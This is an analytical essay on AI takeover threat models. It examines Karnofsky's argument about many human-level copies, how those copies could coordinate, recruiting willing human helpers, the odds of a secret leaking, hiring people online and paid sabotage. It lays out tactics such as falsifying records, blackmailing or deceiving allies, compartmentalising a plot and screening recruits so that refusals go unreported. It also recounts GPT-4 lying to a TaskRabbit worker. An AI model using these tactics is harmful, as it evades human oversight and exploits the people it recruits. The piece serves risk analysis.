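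Commenters on the Mechanize essay also argued about money. One objected that its authors run a company that profits from faster AI. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and depends on donors who fear extinction. Neither point bears on whether an AI could design a self-copying machine.

Parts of the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable are easier to test than the whole. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has made a video version of the story, and its page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* matches parts of the story with published research. Most of that research is about how AI systems behave, such as whether they resist shutdown or notice that they are being tested. None of the listed titles is about whether an AI could invent a decisive technology with few experiments.

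Researchers could extend Jaffe and Sherburn's prediction test to chemistry, materials and robotics by describing an experiment to a model, recording its prediction and then running the experiment. If models kept improving at mathematics but still predicted physical results badly, the fast version of the laboratory story would become much less believable. If their errors shrank until only random variation remained, an AI could skip most of the experiments and would mainly need to find somebody to build the machine.

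## Many human-level copies in place of superhuman skill

The persuasion, hacking and research routes all start with an AI that is far better than people at something. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more able than people could also defeat humanity, if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which covers both takeover and extinction. He assumes each AI can do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He compares the AIs to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, rivalling ours in size, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

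### Several hundred million copies

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has enough computing to train one can also run a great many copies. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036 and takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same amount could run about 300 million copies for one year.

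The world has about five billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6% of that number (Karnofsky says 5 to 10%). They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one.

### From copies to a headquarters

In Karnofsky's main scenario, the company that owns the AI puts the copies to work for profit. The copies earn money that pays for more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on existing hardware, so their number could soon reach billions. Most of them behave well in the meantime, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are bound to fail.

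Humans could still shut down the data centres, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build robots. They recruit human allies to rent or buy it, and give these allies inventions and instructions for making money. Some allies are deceived or blackmailed, while others accept a sincere promise that the AIs will probably be in charge one day and will treat their friends better. Because a person owns the property on paper, the authorities may see nothing unusual. The AIs could also falsify a company's records so that its servers seem to be doing the company's work. Eventually the headquarters has enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

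Restricting the number of copies might not prevent this. A single escaped AI could hack into a few servers, find some allies and start earning money. To outsiders, it might look like a small finance firm.

The AIs may find it harder to earn money than Karnofsky suggests. In 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 from a human engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. For every hour it sold at the human price, an AI could pay for at least five more hours of its own work. But it could charge that much only while few others offered the same service. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, and competition would push the AI's prices down too. Financial trading has a similar problem, because a million copies of one trader would all spot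 the same bargain at once.

Hardware may also be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. An AI that wanted more servers would have to outbid companies that also wanted them. It could probably still earn millions of dollars, but growing to billions of copies would be much harder.

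One online critique of Karnofsky's claims tries to imagine the world around 2036 and questions whether anyone could put so many workers to use. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million staff would have to invent jobs and a chain of command for them. New products would still need prototypes, factories and regulators' approval, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up. Copies could manage other copies, which would help with organizing the workforce but not much with the other problems.

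The same critique also makes one part of the plan, getting a headquarters, look easier. By 2036 rival powers may see AI as a military asset and house it in fortified sites with their own electricity and loyal staff. A government would then have built the headquarters without any AI having to persuade it.

### The estimate with newer figures

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, so Karnofsky's hypothetical run is 2,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word). A copy of a similar model writing 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, would need between 3.5 × 10¹² and 2.1 × 10¹³ operations a second. By the same calculation as Karnofsky's, the computing that trained Grok 4 could run 0.75 to 4.5 million such copies for a year. The true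 figure would be lower, because this ignores the text that the copies have to read.

But a developer can use more than the machines it trained on. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, and its newer models use as much computing per task as GPT-5 did, it could now run about 32 million workers.

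Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips manufacturers worldwide could make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of memory, and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip could run. The table compares all these results with Karnofsky's 300 million.

| Hardware | Copies or workers at once | Compared with 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| The computing that trained Grok 4, spread over a year | 0.75 to 4.5 million | 70 to 400 times fewer |
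| OpenAI's chips for running models, late 2026 | About 32 million (1.8 million to 1.4 billion) | About 9 times fewer |
| The world's AI chips from 2025 to 2027, running the most capable models | 30 to 170 million | 2 to 10 times fewer |
| The same chips, running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 6 times more |

The OpenAI figure is based on eight-hour working days, while Karnofsky's copies work around the clock. If each of his copies counts as three workers, the OpenAI figure falls short of his by a factor of nearly 30.

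The range for OpenAI is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing it takes to do one person's work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in a working day, but GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on programming tasks that take people an hour. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only 100,000 workers.

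Karnofsky's figure is therefore much too high for one developer today, but about right for all the world's AI by the end of 2027. That weakens his argument because the world's AIs come from many companies, so there is less reason to expect them to be on the same side.

### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. Assuming a motive is reasonable when asking what AI could do, but this assumption gives millions of systems the same motive at once.

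Copies of one model have had identical training, so they may well have similar goals, but they don't always behave alike. Mythos 5, for example, attacked in 60% of UK AISI's simulated runs. A copy that won't join a plot may also report it. Suppose 10,000 copies know about a plan, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting a human. The chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. In practice, their decisions would probably be far from independent, so if one copy kept quiet, most of the others might too.

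The AIs would also have to communicate without anyone noticing. Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. A critic replied online that a person could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. The critic argued more broadly that anything that helps AIs check each other's intentions, such as a way to inspect each other's workings, would also help human overseers.

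This is a serious difficulty for AIs from different companies, which would have to find some way to trust each other. Copies of one model have an easier task, since each can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. They might not even need a message to know when to start. In April 1974, the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship moved when a radio station played a particular song. The officers had secretly agreed on the song beforehand, but identical copies might all pick the same obvious moment without any agreement, such as the announcement of a plan to shut them down. But a shared starting signal wouldn't settle which of the thousands of copies should rent the warehouse. To divide up the work, they would have to exchange messages, which leave records.

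### Whose side the other AIs would be on

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might stop any one group of AIs from taking over. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans.

The reply is correct if nearly all AIs turn against people, but much less convincing if only one company's model does. Copies of that model would face other AIs as capable as themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top labs, although OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry in 2025 and may come to use more of it. Companies also want their AIs to follow instructions, and would probably use other AIs to monitor them.

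Several companies' models might go wrong together, because developers use similar methods and some may copy the first design that works. A country that has fallen behind in AI may also skip safety work to catch up. But a rival AI with its own goals might not join the rebellion. It might side with whoever made the best offer, and humans would start with most of the land, factories and soldiers to bargain with.

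### Switching off the servers

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These two governments could therefore shut down most of it if they agreed to. They would have to be very sure of the danger first, because every business that relied on AI would stop working too. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

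Karnofsky also thinks that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AIs, possibly underground. The figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* imply that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could run between 300 and 3,600 copies of Kimi K2.6, a capable model that anyone can download, with each copy writing 35 tokens a second. The number depends on how much text each copy keeps in memory. A million copies would need between 280 and 3,400 racks. Each rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so together they would use between 34 and 400 megawatts, enough for tens or hundreds of thousands of homes.

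The electricity company would notice a customer of that size even if the racks were underground, but it might not be suspicious, because many companies are building data centres. The AIs could also divide themselves among dozens of smaller sites, which would make them harder to find but would require more allies, any of whom might reveal the plan.

### Whether number and speed are superhuman

Each copy in this argument is no better than a skilled person, but 300 million copies working together would easily be superhuman even in the strongest sense, which compares an AI with organisations. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, who sleep and can't be duplicated.

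Speed can make even one human-level copy superhuman. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. A human-level copy at that speed would do a year's thinking in about a week. A human organisation can't fit a year of one person's thinking into a week by hiring more people.

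Genewein and colleagues count a system as an ASI if, in a year or less, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of specialists working for ten years. A human-level copy running at 50 times human speed does ten years of thinking in 73 days, so a hundred thousand well-coordinated copies might meet this definition on problems that need only thought. They would fail on problems that need slow experiments. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require any one AI to be brilliant, but the organisation of copies it relies on may itself be a superintelligence.

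The difference between many human-level copies and superhuman skill still matters, because extra copies help much more with some skills than with others. If one expert would need 50 years to find a flaw in a large program, 10,000 copies could divide up the code and find it in about two days. The work of persuading a particular security guard couldn't be divided up this way. He would stop replying after a few messages, and the other copies would do better to write to somebody else.

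## Finding willing people instead of persuading unwilling ones

An AI that needs a security guard's help, but not a particular guard's, may not have to change anyone's mind. It can ask a hundred guards and hire the one who says yes, selecting someone who was already willing instead of persuading someone who wasn't. A large audience can therefore replace persuasive skill, to an extent that depends on how many people are willing and what the others do after refusing.

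### Who counts as willing

Collaborators differ in whether they know they are working for an AI, whether they know what the work is for, and why they help. They may help for pay, out of fear, from belief or affection, or for their own advantage. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, the online critique of Karnofsky's argument, describes a scenario in which governments that fear their rivals house AI in fortified sites. Those governments would be helping for their own advantage.

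Willing collaborators know about the AI, though not necessarily the purpose, and help for any of these reasons except fear. The table applies this definition to some awkward cases.

| Collaborator | Knows it's an AI? | Knows the purpose? | Reason | Willing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A courier who has never wondered who his client is | No | No | Pay | No |
| A courier who suspects an AI and avoids finding out | As good as | No | Pay | Yes |
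| An engineer who thinks AI should inherit the world | Yes | Yes | Belief | Yes |
| An officer who thinks he is using the AI to seize power | Yes | Only his own | Advantage | Yes |
| A clerk whom the AI is blackmailing | Yes | Perhaps | Fear | No |

The courier is hard to classify because he never asks. Criminal law has a similar problem with "innocent agents", people who carry out a crime for someone else without knowing it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the idea to people who work for AI agents. He cites an English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder. But Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and takes care not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. The same rule seems right here, so a courier who suspects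 that his client is an AI and would rather not know counts as willing.

Under the definition used here, the courier is a willing collaborator if he knows that his client is an AI, even if he honestly believes the parcels contain books. In that case he is innocent in law, because he doesn't know about the crime.

The officer would say the AI works for him. He counts as willing because he knows his partner is an AI and wants the arrangement, even though he is wrong about what it will lead to. The engineer is the simplest case, and he might offer his help before the AI asked.

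Knowing whether someone is willing helps predict how they would respond to a warning. The courier who has never wondered about his client might stop if somebody told him it was an AI. The engineer already knows that, so the same warning would tell him nothing new. The officer might stop if he learned what the AI wanted, but he has good reasons not to believe it. The clerk would like to stop and needs protection more than information. People can also move from one category to another. An accountant may take a job for the money, then carry on out of fear once she realises she could go to prison for it.

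### A large audience in place of skill

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them would knowingly help an AI take power, that would be 12,000 people.

An AI that had to persuade all of twenty specific people would almost certainly fail, even with a 70% chance of success with each. If any twenty people would do, an AI refused by 99 of every 100 people would still recruit twenty after messaging about 2,000 on average, which software could do in minutes.

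The 12,000 figure relies on an invented rate of one in 100,000, because nobody has measured how many people would help an AI take power. The company also controls access to the chatbot's users. The chatbot talks to each user separately, so it would need access to the company's records to search everyone's conversations for likely helpers. An AI that had escaped onto rented servers would have to build its own audience.

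Willing people may also be unable to do what the AI needs. Suppose it needs somebody who works in a data centre, and one user in 10,000 does. If these workers are as likely as anyone else to be willing, only one or two of the 12,000 willing users will have the right job. They may be less willing than other users. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks that security experts, engineers and perhaps criminals would be the most practical recruits, but that these groups seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI. This is one person's impression from reading posts online, and it concerns only affection. An engineer who feels nothing for a chatbot might still take its money.

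The AI would then have to recognise the people it wants, and conversations contain clues. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But it also warns that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more people without it than people with it.

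Suppose one in 100,000 of an AI's 1.2 billion users is willing to help it, and a test identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The test would correctly flag 10,800 people and wrongly flag about 1.2 million, so fewer than 1% of those flagged would say yes. That is still much better than approaching users at random, which would take about 100,000 attempts for each recruit.

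### What refusals cost

If 1% of the people the AI approaches agree to help, it must approach about 100 people to find each recruit. If each of the 99 who refuse has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the AI should expect about ten reports for each recruit.

The AI would probably be reported before it found its first recruit. Each approach has a 1% chance of producing a recruit and a 9.9% chance of producing a report, so the chance that a recruit comes first is 1 ÷ 10.9, or about 9%. The chance of finding ten recruits before anyone reports it is less than one in twenty billion.

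Email scammers have a similar problem, except that approaching an unsuitable target wastes their time rather than exposing them. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that their far-fetched stories of West African riches help them avoid such targets. Most people find the story comical and delete the email, so anyone who replies is unusually gullible and worth the scammer's time.

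An AI could recruit in the same way by advertising openly for people who don't mind working for an AI. Those who disliked the idea would ignore the advertisement and have nothing alarming to report. If the chance of a report after each refusal fell from 10% to 0.1%, the AI would have about a 91% chance of finding a recruit before anyone reported it. It would still have to ask the recruit for something more serious later, but it would be asking one person it already knew instead of a hundred strangers.

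Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails catch victims. New scammers may use the old story because they lack the resources for a better one. Herley could be wrong about why scammers write as they do, but his arithmetic about unsuitable targets would still hold.

Herley's analysis also shows that when suitable targets become scarcer, an attacker has to limit himself to those who stand out most clearly, so a tenfold fall in their density can reduce the number he finds a thousandfold. If they are rare enough, he can't learn to recognise them, because he would have to find many of them first. The AI might therefore find very few of the 12,000 willing users who exist. It could practise identifying people who would do a harmless odd job for it, such as delivering a parcel, but many of those people would not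 help it take over a country.

A report matters only if someone believes it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that around 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 such people. Some of them may believe that a chatbot has given them a secret mission, and people could easily overlook a few true reports among the false ones. But someone making a true report would have the messages, and the company could check them against its records.

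### Keeping the secret

People who agree to help could also expose the plan, and they remain a risk for longer than people who refuse. If each helper who knows about the plan has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, the probability that ten helpers keep it secret for a year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. For 100 helpers it is about 0.37, and for 1,000 it is about one in 23,000.

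The 1% is another guess. The best-known attempt to estimate the real figure is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to test whether a hoax as large as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. In the model, any leak by a conspirator ends the conspiracy. If N people each have a probability p of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one does is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

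Grimes treats φ as the expected number of failures a year. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: PRISM, the surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to p. The results ranged from about 0.0004% a year for PRISM to 0.0245% for the FBI. Even at the lower figure, a group could have only about 2,500 members if it wanted to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and 1,257 for ten years.

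The 1% assumed above is 40 to 2,400 times these estimates. Much of the difference comes from whom Grimes counted. For PRISM, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although he accepted that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. For the FBI, he used 500 forensic staff, although the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal involved only 28 specialists. Repeating his calculation with those 28 gives about 0.44%, which is much closer to 1%.

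The next table shows a group's chance of keeping its secret for one year at each of these rates, calculated by multiplying together each member's chance of staying silent. Grimes's formula can't be used for very large groups because φ, the expected number of leaks per year, never exceeds one. The formula therefore gives even a million careless conspirators a 37% chance of lasting a year.

| Chance that each member exposes the secret in a year | 10 members | 100 members | 1,000 members |
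|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, whole staff) | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 0.0245% (FBI, all forensic staff) | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.44% (FBI, hair analysts only) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 1% (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

Ten people could probably keep a secret for a year at any of these rates, but whether 1,000 could depends almost entirely on which rate is right.

Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical mistake. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment posted on the journal's website three days after the paper appeared, pointed out that some of the curves were impossible. For groups that shrink as their members die, they showed the chance that the secret had already come out rising and then falling. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula that March in *Correction*, but the results for groups of constant size, including the limits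 of 2,500 and 1,257 people, did not change. In the same discussion, another reader objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one result was more than 50 times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

Hagen's more basic objection, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), is that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true rate of exposure could be lower than Grimes estimated. Hagen also criticises Grimes for counting whole staffs as conspirators, which pushes the estimate down by spreading one leak over thousands of people who had nothing to leak. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

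Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Several insiders had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did in 2013, and little happened. Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Many conspiracies also need only temporary secrecy. This point matters most for a takeover, because an AI has to hide its plan only until people can no longer undo the result.

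Grimes's cases are an imperfect guide to how an AI's helpers would behave. His conspirators were mostly government employees with careers to protect, and strangers an AI had met online might talk more freely. But helpers who had knowingly broken the law would have more reason to keep quiet than an innocent agent, who could go to the police without fear.

### Dividing the work

Grimes accepts that only people who know about a deception count towards N, so an AI could protect its secret by telling very few people. Krook compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan, and the others learn just enough to play their parts.

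Keeping most helpers ignorant of the plan makes exposure much less likely. Suppose 10 of the AI's 1,000 helpers know the plan, and each has the usual 1% chance of exposing it in a year. The other 990 know nothing, but each has a 0.01% chance of discovering something and reporting it. The chance that the plan stays secret for the year is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁹⁰, or about 0.82, compared with almost zero if all 1,000 knew.

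An AI has an advantage over human plotters because it can supervise every worker itself, without managers who know large parts of the plan. But all the instructions and payments then come from one source, so an investigator who found one worker's messages might be able to trace the rest.

However, the AI can't rely on workers who know so little to protect it. A woman who has leased a building for what she thinks is an ordinary data company won't hide the servers when the police arrive, and will probably unlock the door for them. She may also do damage by accident, for instance by inviting an inspector to look at the wiring. The AI can't warn her against this without giving her a reason to wonder why.

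Uninformed workers could therefore supply much of the money and physical labour that a takeover needs, but they would be little help in avoiding shutdown or overcoming opposition. Those tasks need people who will take risks for the AI, and they have to know there is something to defend. The AI could give them a false purpose, as it does with the officer, but it would have to keep the lie believable as events unfolded.

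The AI could also recruit some of its allies openly. Exposure would hurt it only by revealing something people would try to stop. If thousands of people already worked for AIs legally, a newspaper story about a few more would probably not cause much alarm.

### When selection is enough

An AI that can choose whom to ask doesn't need superhuman persuasion when many people could do the job and a refusal would do little to set it back. Renting an office meets both conditions, as does finding a programmer who will maintain servers for an AI without asking what they do. An AI with the social skill of a competent recruiter could fill such jobs, and more persuasive skill would only help it fill them faster.

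Looking for willing people doesn't help when the AI needs one particular person, such as a president or the only engineer with a certain key. If that person is unwilling, the AI has to persuade or coerce them, or find a plan that doesn't involve them.

Many cases fall between these two. Suppose any one of 50 engineers could let an AI copy itself out of a company, and each engineer who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting the request. If 1% would agree, the AI has about a 9% chance of getting a copy out before the first report. If it were persuasive enough that 5% would agree, its chance would be 34%, and for a chance of about 80%, it would need 30% to agree. Getting that many engineers to betray their employer would take remarkable skill, but much less than winning over twenty named people.

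A little persuasive skill can also enlarge the pool of willing people, even if it hardly affects the average person. Suppose willingness to help an AI varies the way height does, with most people near the average and very few at the extremes, and one person in 100,000 is willing enough to act. Among 1.2 billion people, that is 12,000. A message that moved everyone by a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small effect, would more than double the number, to about 29,000. Real attitudes may not follow this pattern at the extremes, and the message would have to reach everyone.

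Even 29,000 willing people scattered around the world would not be enough for a plan that needs most of the soldiers in one country. Few of those soldiers would already be on the AI's side, so it would have to win over many others or find someone whose orders they already follow.

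## People who are hired, deceived or pressured

An AI that wants a parcel moved from one building to another can hire someone with no loyalty to it. People carry parcels for strangers every day for money, without asking what is inside.

The best-known early case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources by itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and invent an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

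The TaskRabbit case is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone unaided. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit after the model got stuck signing up for a CAPTCHA-solving service. The lie was GPT-4's own idea, but it may have been unnecessary, since the worker might not have minded helping a robot.

Newer models need less of this kind of help. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark with ten kinds of CAPTCHA, GPT-5.4 solved five kinds every time, even on cluttered web pages, but failed about three quarters of its attempts at two others. Even a model that can solve every on-screen puzzle still needs people for physical tasks such as collecting a package.

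### Hiring through a website

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for such jobs. An agent can connect to the site directly, without a person filling in any forms. The customer, whether a person or an AI agent, posts a task with a location, a price and the proof required, such as a photograph, then chooses among the people who apply. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the worker's proof. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, although a profile shows only that somebody signed up.

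Most of the customers seem to be human. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 "agent" or "bot", and 31 "other". Users or the platform choose the labels, and outsiders can't verify them. The 72 agent listings were posted under only 20 display names.

The site's labels may be badly wrong, so a worker can't tell from them who the employer is. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked at 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that 99 had arrived through channels meant for software, all of them labelled "human". This doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, because a person can use those channels too. But one account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand.

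Mehta and Deshkumar found that the listings offered a median of $25 per worker, and more than a third offered less than $10. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for 40,000 jobs. One account using the name "Clawdia" wanted someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another using the name "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location recorded in the file. Several listings told workers to phone a public library and send their answers to an address where software would collect them.

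An employer with no body also has to check that workers have done the job. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings required a photograph and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. The employer may therefore learn a lot about the worker, who learns almost nothing about the employer. Physical work appeared in 75% of the agent-labelled listings and 45% of the human-labelled ones, but there were so few agent accounts that YeckehZaare treats such differences as something to test.

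*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a newspaper report on the site, describes two jobs that show how little explanation some workers need. Someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", though a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site had posted the job and offered $70. In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, although the listing gave no reason for the task.

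Both jobs were harmless, and somebody who will walk in circles for €9 might still refuse to leave an unmarked box beside a power station. These examples also include only people who accepted, so we learn little about how many others read the listings and didn't take the jobs.

### Shops with an AI manager

Some people already work for an AI. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, rented a shop in San Francisco and put an AI called Luna in charge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, but has not yet made a profit.

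Luna could recruit people but was bad at managing them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

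The company also has a café in Stockholm, run by an AI called Mona. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mona was worse at ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and when it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

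These experiments are good evidence that people will take ordinary jobs under an AI. They are weaker evidence about an AI acting alone, because Andon Labs signed the lease, legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. An escaped AI would need a person or company to do the same. Later systems may not share Luna's poor memory, since Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much less capable than Anthropic's best models.

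The baristas also noticed what was odd and talked about it. An AI's helpers would do the same in a takeover, whether or not that served the AI's goals.

### People directed by AI before robots

The jobs on RentAHuman are mostly simple. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, argues that AI will soon direct people through much harder work, well before robots can do it. Many physical tasks are hard for robots but easy for people, and the expensive part of a skilled job is often the knowledge. An AI could provide that knowledge through a phone or camera glasses while a person does the physical work.

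Satellite navigation already works this way, with software choosing the route and the driver handling the car. Kaufman also describes publishing a music app in Apple's App Store with an AI's help. The AI worked out the steps, changed the code and told Kaufman which buttons to press. It left Kaufman the jobs it couldn't do, such as whistling for a demonstration video and registering as a developer. The app passed review on the first attempt. Kaufman gave the process just enough attention to avoid doing anything stupid, and expects people to give even less as the systems improve.

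Kaufman thinks an AI could most easily direct novices in jobs where the movements are fairly simple, timing isn't critical and employers pay mainly for knowledge and judgement. Heating and air-conditioning repair might come first, because it often requires no licence, followed by electrical work and, much later, surgery. Driving is a poor candidate, because directions don't help somebody who can't already drive. An AI might also direct novices through 90% of a job and leave the rest to a few professionals.

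The App Store example happened almost entirely on a computer, where the AI could see the results of each step. An electrician's apprentice works beside someone who can take the tool away before an accident, but an AI guiding a novice through a camera can't do that. The novice may point the camera at the wrong thing, and the AI may not learn of a mistake until a fire has started. This objection applies mainly to harder jobs, though, and an AI could start with easier ones.

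If Kaufman is right, an AI could use a much larger pool of workers, because it wouldn't need an engineer who understood what the equipment was for. Somebody who had never seen such equipment could do the work, and would also be less likely to ask awkward questions.

Having an AI direct the workers wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of people required. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a superintelligence that pays millions of people to build factories in special economic zones and coaches unskilled workers through every step by phone until robots can take over. That workforce is closer to Lee's estimate of what an AI would need than to Cotra's. Nobody could hire millions of construction workers in secret, but a company with a government's approval wouldn't need to.

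RetailWire reports that Andon Labs' founders also expect AI to replace the managers of manual workers before it replaces the workers. If they are right, taking orders from software will soon be normal, and an AI's instructions will attract less attention.

### Sabotage by paid strangers

Humans have already hired strangers online to do serious damage. European governments expelled hundreds of suspected Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's intelligence services then relied more on people they recruited through the messaging app Telegram. Many recruits never met whoever gave them orders, and some didn't know which country they were working for.

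| Case | Pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti, leaflets and cameras along railways in Poland, 2023 | From a few dollars for small jobs to several hundred for a camera | A court convicted 14 people |
| Arson at a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine, March 2024 | The handler refused to pay, complaining that the group had acted too early | The fire did about £1 million of damage; the organiser received 17 years |
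| Arson at an IKEA shop in Vilnius, May 2024 | A promise of €10,000 and a used BMW | The shop caught fire at night; police arrested a teenager before a second planned attack |
| Attempted arson at a Prague bus depot, June 2024 | A promise of about $3,000 | Staff put out the fire; police caught the man within days, and he received eight years |

The attackers in these cases were poorly paid, careless and easy to replace. The London group filmed the fire it set. An employer who isn't present wants proof that the job was done, as RentAHuman's customers do, but the video also gives the police evidence.

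Nobody has a reliable failure rate for this kind of sabotage. Every case in the table ended in arrests, but this is mostly because the details became public through trials. An unexplained fire may have been an accident or a successful attack. Ukraine, where Russia recruits in the same way, had arrested more than 700 people for such work by the middle of 2025, about a quarter of them under 18. An arrest rate can't be calculated from that figure without knowing how many others got away.

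High arrest rates might not matter much to the employer, because a recruit who knows only a Telegram account can't reveal much and a replacement costs a few thousand dollars. An AI could work the same way and run thousands of conversations at once. Its one serious disadvantage would be that its servers might be in a country whose government was looking for them, while Russian handlers live in Russia, out of reach of European police.

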